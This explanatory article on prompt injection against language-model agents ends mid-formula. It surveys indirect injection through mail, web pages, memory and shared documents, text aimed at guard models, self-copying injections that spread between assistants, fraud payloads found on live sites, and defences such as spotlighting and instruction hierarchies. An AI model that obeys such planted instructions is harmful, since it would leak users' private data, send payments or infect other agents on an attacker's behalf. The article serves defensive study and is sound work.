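# Prompt injection in AI systems with guard models and monitors

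## What prompt injection is and which parts of a system it can reach

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker puts an instruction in text that the software will give the model to process, such as a document to translate or an email to summarise. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker controls some of what the software does next, without needing a password or a flaw in the ordinary code.

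Prompt injection works because the program combines a developer's standing instructions with whatever the user typed and whatever a tool fetched, and the model reads the result as one run of text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report on the company's own models, attributes the problem to current models not perfectly distinguishing the instructions they should trust from the data they should not. When models could only answer in words, the harm was mostly embarrassment. An agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, can send mail or move money with the user's permissions. Anyone who gets an instruction into what the agent reads can do the same.

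Any text that someone other than the user or developer could have written counts as untrusted data, which for an email assistant includes nearly the whole inbox.

### Origin of the term

The name "prompt injection" spread from a blog post of 12 September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). In it, the programmer Simon Willison applied the name to an attack that Riley Goodside had shown the day before. Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again when Goodside added a warning to the request that the text might contain tricks. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month.

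Willison named prompt injection for its likeness to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's text, the visitor can type part of a command and the database will execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. An OpenAI model with two such inputs already existed, but injections in its data input still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that this fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, takes a similar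 view. It calls a system built on a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to manage the risk, since they cannot count on removing it.

The 2022 post also discussed asking a second model whether an attack had taken place. Marco Buono had supplied a counterexample in which the planted text also included a line aimed at the detector, and the detector reported that nothing was wrong. This was a single example on a 2022 model, but every later defence that uses one language model to check another has to handle this kind of attack.

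### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In Goodside's examples, the attacker typed the instruction into the program himself. This is direct prompt injection, and it mostly puts the developer at risk, because their translation tool or Twitter bot starts producing something else. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in an email, a web page or a tool result. The system fetches it, and the attack harms an innocent user.

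Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They pointed out that once an application searches the web or opens mail, an attacker only has to publish a page or send a message. The routes they listed were text placed where a search will find it, mail sent directly to an assistant, snippets that users copy and paste, and instructions hidden from human readers on a page or inside an image. They also listed possible harms, including data theft, fraud, false summaries and assistants that stop working.

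To test this, they built a mock assistant on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, with tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending mail, looking up contacts and storing notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so the assistant touched no real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, using pages stored on their own machine. Planted instructions steered both assistants, and in most cases the model kept following them for the rest of the session. Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed a known kind of jailbreak, but not when the same kind of text was inside a page. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, were less successful, and their effect shrank considerably in larger programs. The paper shows that the attack was possible on the systems of early 2023, but it gives no success rates.

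Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, in which someone tries to get output that a model's developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon, usually by typing to the model directly. A prompt injection attacker wants to hijack a system that is working for somebody else. Willison (2024) objected to the confusion in the post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Under his definitions, which another blogger quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application combines trusted and untrusted text. Shi and colleagues instead class jailbreaking as a type of direct prompt injection, but this disagreement makes no difference for indirect injection.

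The two attacks look different to a filter. A jailbreak that requests weapon instructions is objectionable on its face, but an injected request to forward last month's sales figures reads like ordinary office prose and is an attack only because of who wrote it. Willison (2025), in the running series of posts *Prompt injection*, therefore warned buyers that a detector trained on jailbreaks may miss prompt injections. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a model that never produces harmful content could still follow a planted instruction, because the instruction looks legitimate.

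An attack can make an agent run hostile code without being prompt injection. In August 2026 Willison (2026) described an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and then accepted a reader's correction that it was not really prompt injection. The agent had run hostile code that it picked up from its surroundings, but the model had never followed a planted instruction. Defences against injection may or may not help against such attacks.

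### The parts of the system

A product built to defend against prompt injection has components beyond a model and some tools. The arrangement below is simplified, and real products leave out or merge some parts.

```
user's request --> guard model --> MAIN MODEL --> proposed action
                        ^                               |
                        |                            monitor
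                        |                               |
                        |                          policy layer
                        |                               |
                        +------- fetched data <------- tool
```

| Part | What it reads | What it outputs | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | The developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the tools, fetched data | An answer, or a proposed tool call | The whole attack, if it treats the planted instruction as mere text |
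| Tool | The details of a call, such as recipient and message | Fetched data, or a change in the world (a sent email) | Nothing by itself |
| Guard model | Text on its way into or out of the main model | A verdict, safe or unsafe | A planted instruction before the main model reads it, or a bad answer before the user does |
| Monitor | The proposed action, often with the request and the record of steps so far | Allow or block | An action that does not fit the task |
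| Policy layer | The name and details of the proposed call | Permit or refuse, by fixed rules | Any action that a rule covers, whatever led the model to propose it |

A guard model classifies text, and a monitor judges what the agent is about to do. Both are models, and vendors use the two terms loosely. The policy layer is ordinary code and involves no judgement.

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of a monitor. It decides whether the agent's commands may run, instead of a person approving each one. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT belongs to the policy layer because it restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges, in a description quoted by Willison, that planted instructions can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and distort its answers.

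### One email in the inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their unread mail, and one message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's private messages to an address the attacker controls. Shi and colleagues use nearly the same scenario for their tests. Their attacker cannot change what the user asks and does not know what the private messages contain, but can guess that people ask for summaries of their mail.

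The main model first proposes a call to the tool that reads mail. The user asked for this, so the monitor and the policy layer should not block it. The tool returns the unread messages, including the hostile one, and the guard model classifies them. If it flags the hostile message, the program can drop the message or halt. If it does not, the main model's input now contains the user's request, the private mail and the attacker's instruction.

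The main model may now write the summary, in which case the attack has failed, or it may propose a call that forwards the mail. A monitor that compares this call with the user's request has good grounds for blocking it, because a summary does not require sending anything. The grounds are weaker if the user asked the assistant to read the mail and deal with whatever needed attention. A policy layer might refuse any message to an address outside the user's contacts, and the attacker's wording has no effect on such a rule. But the rule covers only the cases its author thought of, and it also blocks messages the user wants to send to someone new.

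The instruction could also have asked for something less conspicuous. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a hotel listing that gets the model to recommend that hotel every time. In the mail example, the equivalent is an instruction to leave one message out of the summary. The agent then takes no suspicious action for the monitor or the policy layer to catch, so only the guard model and the main model can stop the attack.

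The attacker's text can reach any part of the system that is a language model and has the text in its input. This includes the main model, the guard model, which is there to check untrusted data, and the monitor, if the record of steps it receives includes the email. The text can't reach the policy layer this way because that layer is not a language model, but the attacker can still influence the recipient or the amount in the call it checks. This is why the NCSC advises putting more weight on safeguards that are not language models and that constrain what the system can do, and less on keeping hostile text out.

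### Measuring an attack and a defence

Three numbers recur in the research.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker's goal is reached. Shi and colleagues write the model's output as

$$y = M(\text{combine}(x_{user}, d_{priv}, x_{adv}))$$

where $x_{user}$ is the user's request, $d_{priv}$ the private data, $x_{adv}$ the attacker's text and $M$ the model. An attempt scores 1 if $y$ contains the tool call the attacker wanted, in the correct format and with the private data in it, and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average score over the test cases. They used 500 cases in each scenario, with private data that the attacker's text had not met before, and reported the rate for the best text each attack method had found. Other papers average over many texts, or count a case as lost if any one of several texts succeeds. On the same system these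 give different percentages, and a comparison between papers has to start by checking which one each used.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a guard or monitor wrongly flags. Even a low rate adds up over many inputs. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless emails, a summary of twenty of them has about a one in three chance of triggering at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33, if the errors are independent). Repetition also helps the attacker. A text that works once in a hundred tries has about a 63% chance of working at least once if it is sent a hundred times, again assuming independence. This is a large part of why Willison has long held that 99% is a failing grade in security.

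Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the system still completes with the defence switched on. The other figures mean little without utility, because an assistant that refuses to open any mail has an attack success rate of zero but can't help with mail.

How the testers chose their attacks matters as much as any of these. A static test runs a fixed list of attacks that weren't written for the particular defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and changes the text until something works. The attacker may see only the system's final output (black-box) or may also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, which give much finer feedback (grey-box). A static test fairly measures protection against people who reuse known attacks, but it is close to worthless for measuring protection against someone targeting this particular system, because a defence can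 block every attack on the list and still fail against a small variation. Willison summarises a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time.

### AgentDojo, the common benchmark

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs released in 2024. It simulates applications in which an agent does office chores, and some of the data the agent reads contains planted instructions.

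Each application has a state, for example an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive filled with invented data, and tools that read or change it. A user task is a request such as paying a bill from a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same application:

| Application | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
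|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The planted text sits in data that the agent has to open to do its job and that an outsider could have written, such as an email body or a web page. Some user tasks take up to 18 tool calls. When the agent has finished, ordinary code inspects the state of the application to check, for example, whether the bill was paid and whether money went to the attacker. Using a language model to grade the runs would be easier to scale, but an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the grader.

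AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it solves the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

The original results concern models that are now two years old and are useful mainly for learning to read the scores. With a single planted message, adapted only to each goal, the attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 45.8% of pairs. Knowing the names of the user and the model raised that to 47.7%, while a wrong guess at either name cut it to about 23%. In the Slack application the rate was 92%, perhaps because the attacker there controls much of what the tools return. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because a weak model often follows the planted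 instructions but fails to complete the attacker's task, which counts as a failed attack. A low success rate can therefore result from incompetence as well as resistance, and the benign utility score helps distinguish the two.

The scores for defences also need to be read together. A small classifier that aborted the run whenever it detected an injection raised so many false alarms that utility dropped significantly. A simpler defence, in which the model picks the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted data, cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. This suits the mail example, because the model can summarise mail without a tool for sending it. It cannot help when the tools for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attacker's, which was true of 17% of the task pairs.

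AgentDojo can be used for both static and adaptive tests. Its designers describe it as a dynamic environment to which researchers can add new attacks, including adaptive ones, while Shi and colleagues cite it as an example of the static benchmarks that the field relies on too heavily. Both descriptions are fair, because a team that tests its defence only against the messages supplied with the benchmark has run a static test. Many AgentDojo results are of this kind.

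Researchers still use it in 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four applications, and *StepGuard* (2026) used it to test a guard placed just before each tool call. The collection has also grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs, so recent percentages and those from 2024 may be based on different cases. *StepGuard* also reports on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes third-party text with helpful instructions that the agent ought to follow. These instructions are difficult for guards to handle, because a guard that has learned to flag every instruction in fetched data will score well against attacks but fail the user by flagging the helpful instructions too.

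## How an injected instruction takes over a model and spreads to other parts

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched email as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It predicts a likely next token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. Every token in the input can influence the prediction, whoever wrote it.

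Developers train chat models on sequences in which special tokens mark the start of each speaker's turn, and a program can wrap an email in tags that identify it as an email. But these labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and they affect the model's output only because training rewarded it for using them. No rule inside the model stops text inside the email tags from working as a command.

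The labels still have some effect. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, had 13 models summarise web pages that contained injected instructions from real sites. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received a snapshot that preserved the page's structure, probably because the structure showed that the instruction was hidden from human readers. But in six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and then carried it out, so a model that can recognise an injection won't necessarily disregard it.

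### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

In the December 2025 NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns that security staff who know SQL injection tend to draw the wrong lesson from it. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or looks up data, so a parameterised query can keep the two apart. With such a query, if someone types part of a database command into the surname box, the engine looks for a customer with that surname and finds nobody. Other old attacks have similar fixes. For example, some ARM processors tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the tags.

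A language model has no distinction between instructions and data to enforce. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". The post gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line asking for approval. A database would store that line as part of a document, but the model processes it as more text about whether to approve the candidate, which is also the subject of the developer's instruction.

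Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, or mark the data more clearly. David C describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. They make an attack less likely to work, but they don't give the guarantee that parameterised queries give against SQL injection. Gavish (2026) similarly writes, in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that this isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. Neither has proved that a fix is impossible, but David C claims there is a good chance nobody will ever find one as complete as the fix for SQL injection.

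The post offers the "confused deputy" as a better comparison, an old computer security term for a program that has more authority than the attacker and can be tricked into using it on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose authority a request carries. But a language model keeps no dependable record of which words in its input led to a request, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore estimate the possible damage by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

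The word "worse" in the post's title refers partly to timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare. David C expects a similar wave of attacks if companies build language models into most of their software before they think about injection, and this time there may be no fix equivalent to the parameterised query.

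### From a fetched email to a tool call

In the mail example, the hostile message reaches the model on its second pass, after the program has fetched the mail and added it to the input. Shi and colleagues write this pass as $y = M(\text{combine}(x_{user}, d_{priv}, x_{adv}))$. The request, the private mail and the attacker's email are separate terms in the formula, but the model receives only the joined text that "combine" produces.

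The output $y$ is also just text, but the program runs any part of it written in the format of a tool call. A call to forward the private mail has the same format whether the user or the attacker asked for it, and the mail leaves from the user's own account.

The attacker has to write $x_{adv}$ without seeing the other two inputs. Shi and colleagues therefore define the best possible attack as the text that succeeds most often on average:

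$$x^*_{adv} = \arg\max_{x_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[A\big(M(\text{combine}(x_{user}, d_{priv}, x_{adv})),\; d_{priv}\big)\right]$$

$A$ is the score for a single attempt, either 1 or 0, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the requests users might make and the private data they might have. A text that scores well works on people the attacker knows nothing about, so the attacker can produce it once and send it to everyone on a mailing list. This is why Shi and colleagues concentrated on these universal attacks.

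### The undefended Gemini 2.0

Researchers measured how hard it is to find an injected instruction that works, using Gemini 2.0 with no defence against injection. Each test conversation contained an invented passport number, social security number or password reset token. The user then asked for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation, and the model received the attacker's text along with it. Three kinds of private data, two applications and two text formats made twelve scenarios, each with 500 test examples.

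Three automated methods searched for that text, two with access to the model's probabilities (grey-box) and one without (black-box). In every scenario, at least one method found a text that worked on over 70% of the test examples. The black-box method did best, with a success rate close to 100% in nearly all scenarios, generally using fewer than a few thousand queries. For a passport number and a plain-text email, its best text succeeded in 99.8% of cases, compared with 66.2% and 74.8% for the other two methods. Password reset tokens were the hardest to steal, probably because the model had to copy about 65 characters, compared with ten or fewer for the other items. Finding a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost the attacker less than $10.

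These figures are for Gemini 2.0 without the further guardrails of the public version. They describe a worst case, where the attacker's text always reaches the model and only the most successful text from each search counts. Google has since replaced the model, first with Gemini 2.5, which it trained on attacks of this kind.

### How the text gains trust on its way

The first model's output often becomes another model's input. Suppose the mail assistant has no tool for sending anything, so the attacker can't get the private messages directly. The assistant can still repeat the attacker's instruction in its summary as a point the user needs to know. If a second agent reads the summary to plan the user's day, it receives the instruction from the user's own assistant, without the stranger's address. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes communication between agents as typically trusted and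 unfiltered. A guard model that checks incoming mail would not examine the summary unless someone also placed it between the two agents.

An injected instruction can gain authority when it is saved to memory. Many assistants keep notes between sessions, and the program adds them to the model's input when a new session starts. If the model has saved an attacker's instruction, it returns alongside preferences that the user really did express. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating rules, personality and memories in text files and loads them at the start of each session without checking who wrote what. The model treats the operating rules as authoritative, so if the agent copies a stranger's group-chat message into them, the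 message gains the owner's authority from the next session on.

Some agents also check a stored task list on a schedule. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines what happens when injected text gets into that list. The model reads the text again at the next scheduled check, without any further action by the attacker. If the agent then posts the text to a channel it shares with other agents, they may save it in their own task lists and spread it in the same way.

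Shared documents and tool results can spread an injected instruction in much the same way. A colleague opens a report because they know the sender, then asks their own assistant to read it. If an agent writes the attacker's text into a calendar entry or customer record, another agent that later looks up that entry receives the text as a routine tool result. In all these cases, the text appears to come from someone the next reader has more reason to trust than the attacker, and usually nothing records where it first came from.

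### How far it spreads

An early study of this kind of spread, *Prompt Infection* (2024) by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, used injected text that instructed each model to pass it on to the next. In most of the multi-agent systems they tried, this self-copying attack did better than one that did not copy itself. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the infection in their study spread faster when all the agents could see a shared message history. In decentralised networks, it grew logistically, accelerating at first and then levelling off as uninfected agents ran out.

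Zhang and colleagues tested an unmodified copy of OpenClaw on an isolated network. Their attacker was an ordinary participant in a chat channel who knew only public information about the framework and could publish web pages and add-on packages. They counted an agent as infected only if it saved the attacker's text in its own settings, acted on it after a restart and passed it to agents it met later. They tried three routes (a web page, an add-on and a direct message) and three harmful goals on five language models, for a total of 2,250 trials. The attack success rate was 63% overall and 82% through the add-on.

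*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, adds that the saved text survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Infections that travelled by web page or add-on averaged more than four hops from agent to agent, in tests that stopped at five. When each model had to repeat the whole text itself, the average was three, because the wording degraded along the way. Running the agents in a temporary sandbox, which prevented them from changing their permanent settings, reduced complete infections to zero. OpenClaw already had this protection, but Zhang and colleagues found that the controls that would break the cycle were switched off in every public configuration they examined.

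OpenClaw agents in a shared channel can at least message one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), by researchers at the University of Cambridge, CISPA and elsewhere, removed that link. In 36 simulated workplaces and households, between 3 and 12 people each had a personal assistant with private memory. The assistants could not communicate and acted only when their own user asked them to read, write or edit something, so nothing could pass between them except documents. The researchers planted an instruction in one document and counted how many assistants came to hold the attacker's goal in memory. An assistant infected by the original document was the first hop, one infected by a document that the first assistant wrote was the second, and so on. They ran each simulation twice per model:

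| Model in every assistant | Assistants infected | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

The first infection is easy with every model, and the differences appear later. The researchers summarise the later hops with a constant chance $p$ that a chain continues, so that the share of runs reaching hop $h$ is

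$$S(h) = S(1)\,p^{\,h-1}$$

The estimated $p$ is 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which halves the number of surviving chains about every two hops, and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The DeepSeek estimate takes into account that nearly all its chains were still going, or had run out of assistants to infect, when the simulation ended.

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted documents, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It spread at a roughly steady rate of about one new assistant every two time steps. An assistant that read an infected document usually adopted the goal (69% of the time for Luna, always for DeepSeek), but most documents the assistants read were clean. Over half of the infected assistants infected no others, but one widely read document in a DeepSeek run kept infecting new readers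 for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the instruction again from the next infected file it read.

The test conditions behind these rates favoured the attacker. The researchers tuned the attack text separately for each model, though they used different workplaces and goals from those in the test, and OpenClaw did not screen what the assistants saved. In the main experiments, the attacker also ran an outside service. Infected assistants sent it their new documents, and it restored the attack text whenever an assistant had garbled it. Strict limits on outgoing traffic would disable this version of the attack. Without the service, the text degraded at each hop, as it did in the direct messages that Zhang and colleagues tested. Where the service was available, 96–100% of infected assistants sent it documents,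 so the attacker also received copies of users' work.

The attack took more work to prepare against stronger models. A working text for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs. The researchers stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, with about a fifth of chains reaching a second assistant. They caution that this doesn't show Grok is immune, since Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage. They also cite a September 2026 report in which OpenAI described self-copying injections that emerged during adversarial training of its models. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls.

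### Attacks found on live websites

Several groups searched the public web for injections in 2026. Khodayari and colleagues published the largest count in April. They searched for 3,963 known phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses that the public archive Common Crawl collected in October 2025, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages.

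Only 13 of these injections sought secret data. About 8,900 tried to disrupt AI systems, usually by asking for random numbers or other junk. About 4,100 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, 3,100 tried to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a telltale phrase, and 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Some injections may count in more than one category. In the Common Crawl portion, the site's own operator had planted about 80% of the injections. Many of these operators were trying to keep scrapers off their pages and can hardly be called attackers.

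On 3 March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, described twelve cases of malicious injection. They included attempts to make agents buy running shoes, delete a database or recommend a phishing site that imitated a betting company. The most elaborate, found in December 2025, was a page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve a scam. Of all the injections in the company's data, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data.

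Google published its own scan of Common Crawl on 23 April 2026. Its researchers found pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to deter AI agents, as well as a small number of attempts to steal data and some to delete files. The malicious injections mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used the more advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025. Google reported a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no absolute number, so the increase may be from a very low base.

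The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes the ten injections Forcepoint found. They included a request for a secret access key, an attempt to make a programming agent delete files, and instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Unit 42 also lists a $5,000 PayPal request, so the companies probably counted some of the same pages, and adding their totals would be a mistake.

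The clearest case of organised fraud came in July. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns whose operators planted instructions in web pages and pushed those pages up the search results so that agents would find them. One posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, and four made the fraudulent payment. Two models accepted the fake DeBank as genuine, but only when they had no link to the real one for comparison.

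Those payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox. The published accounts identify no person or company that lost money or data to an injection on a live website. Unit 42 writes that attackers are actively weaponising the technique, but it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad reviewer. Khodayari and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of injections on live websites. They tested 100 of the injections they had collected on 13 models in four page formats, for 5,200 runs. Small models followed the instruction in 8% of runs on plain text, the highest rate for any group of models. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats. The models were only asked to summarise the page, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent with tools would have done.

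The gap between 8% on live pages and the 70% or more that Shi and colleagues reached against Gemini 2.0 is mostly due to effort, although the models and tasks differ too. Fifty-four stock phrasings account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, and there is no sign that anyone tuned them to a particular model. Shi and colleagues did tune theirs, for less than $10. So the low rate on live pages may reflect attackers' lack of effort so far more than the models' ability to resist a determined attacker.

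The searches were also better at finding crude attacks than subtle ones. Khodayari and colleagues and Google both began with lists of known phrases, which would miss an injection worded like ordinary office prose. A site can also show an injection to AI agents and a clean page to Common Crawl's crawler. The archive leaves out most social media, where injections do appear. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts aimed at AI readers within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. None of these web scans covers private mail and company documents, the route used by EchoLeak, an attack researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

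## Training the main model to disregard instructions in data

If the main model doesn't follow an injected instruction, the attack fails and no other part of the system has to catch it. Developers can encourage this by changing the prompt or by training the model further. They can change the prompt of any model, including one rented from another company, but further training requires access to the model's weights.

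### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting is a way of altering untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from everything else in its input. Microsoft researchers Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three versions. In each, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) explain the marking and tell the model never to obey anything inside the marked text. An email that reads "Lunch at noon" would reach the model like this:

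| Version | What the model receives | Attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<Lunch at noon>>` | about 30% |
| Datamarking | `Lunch^at^noon` | about 3% |
| Encoding (base64) | `THVuY2ggYXQgbm9vbg==` | 0% |

The models were asked to summarise 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations on a single attack, which told the model to reply with one keyword and nothing else. Without a defence, the attack succeeded between 50% and 60% of the time. The test was static and used models from 2023.

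Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language benchmarks, but encoding did, because GPT-3.5 Turbo often decoded the text incorrectly. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4. They advised against relying on delimiters because an attacker who learns the developer's symbols can put them in the email.

Hines and colleagues attribute the effect of spotlighting to the continuous signal it gives the model about where the text came from. Shi and colleagues tested a variant on Gemini that inserted a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. They concluded instead that the marking worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to react to it. If they are right, an attacker who can test against the marked text may find wording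 that still works. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the company's summary of the Gemini work, reports that spotlighting did become much less effective once attacks adapted to it.

### Adding instructions to the prompt

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. Some developers repeat the user's request after the fetched text so that the attacker's words aren't the last thing the model reads. Hines and colleagues found that added instructions made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The instructions helped an older model, text-davinci-003, noticeably more, but many attacks still worked.

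Newer results are better. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 40 tasks for command-line agents, with injected instructions in the files and program output that the agents read. They tested defences on five models, using 20 attacks and tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Explicit instructions against injection cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Wrapping everything the agent read in labelled delimiters cut it by 32.5 percentage points. Paraphrasing the untrusted text was the weakest prompt-level defence. It cut the average rate by 16.3 points and made two of the five models easier to attack.

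The effect of the added instructions on utility varied widely between models. Under attack, the instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate by 42.4 percentage points, perhaps because it was no longer diverted to the attacker's task, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9 points. Developers would need to measure the effect on their own model. The test was also static, so the 14.3% figure does not show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

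### Training an order of authority

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models are vulnerable because they tend to give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They ranked the sources of a model's input, with the system message first, the user second and tool results last, and trained a model to respect the ranking. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones, which the paper calls aligned. If an instruction contradicts the higher-ranked ones or is unrelated to them, it counts as misaligned, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

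Aligned and misaligned instructions need different training examples. For aligned instructions, the researchers split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. In one example, the system message is a request to list the main verbs in a passage, and the passage is itself an instruction to the model. The correct answer lists the verbs in that instruction.

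For indirect injection, Wallace and colleagues started from existing examples of a model browsing the web. They trained a second model by trial and error to insert instructions into the search results that would confuse the first, and kept the original answer as the target. They counted every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. This suits an assistant that only summarises email, but not one whose user has asked it to do what an email from the accounts department requests.

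Wallace and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing the trained model with a copy that had received the same training without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections in the results of tools other than the browser. A system message that merely described the ranking did much worse than training, though the two together sometimes did best. The trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests full of requests designed to look suspicious. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful adversarial attacks would probably still work.

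Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, took up the adversarial part. Their ranking has four levels (system, developer, user, tool), and they define it exactly. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be all possible responses, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the responses that would satisfy the instructions at level $i$, counting down from the top. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

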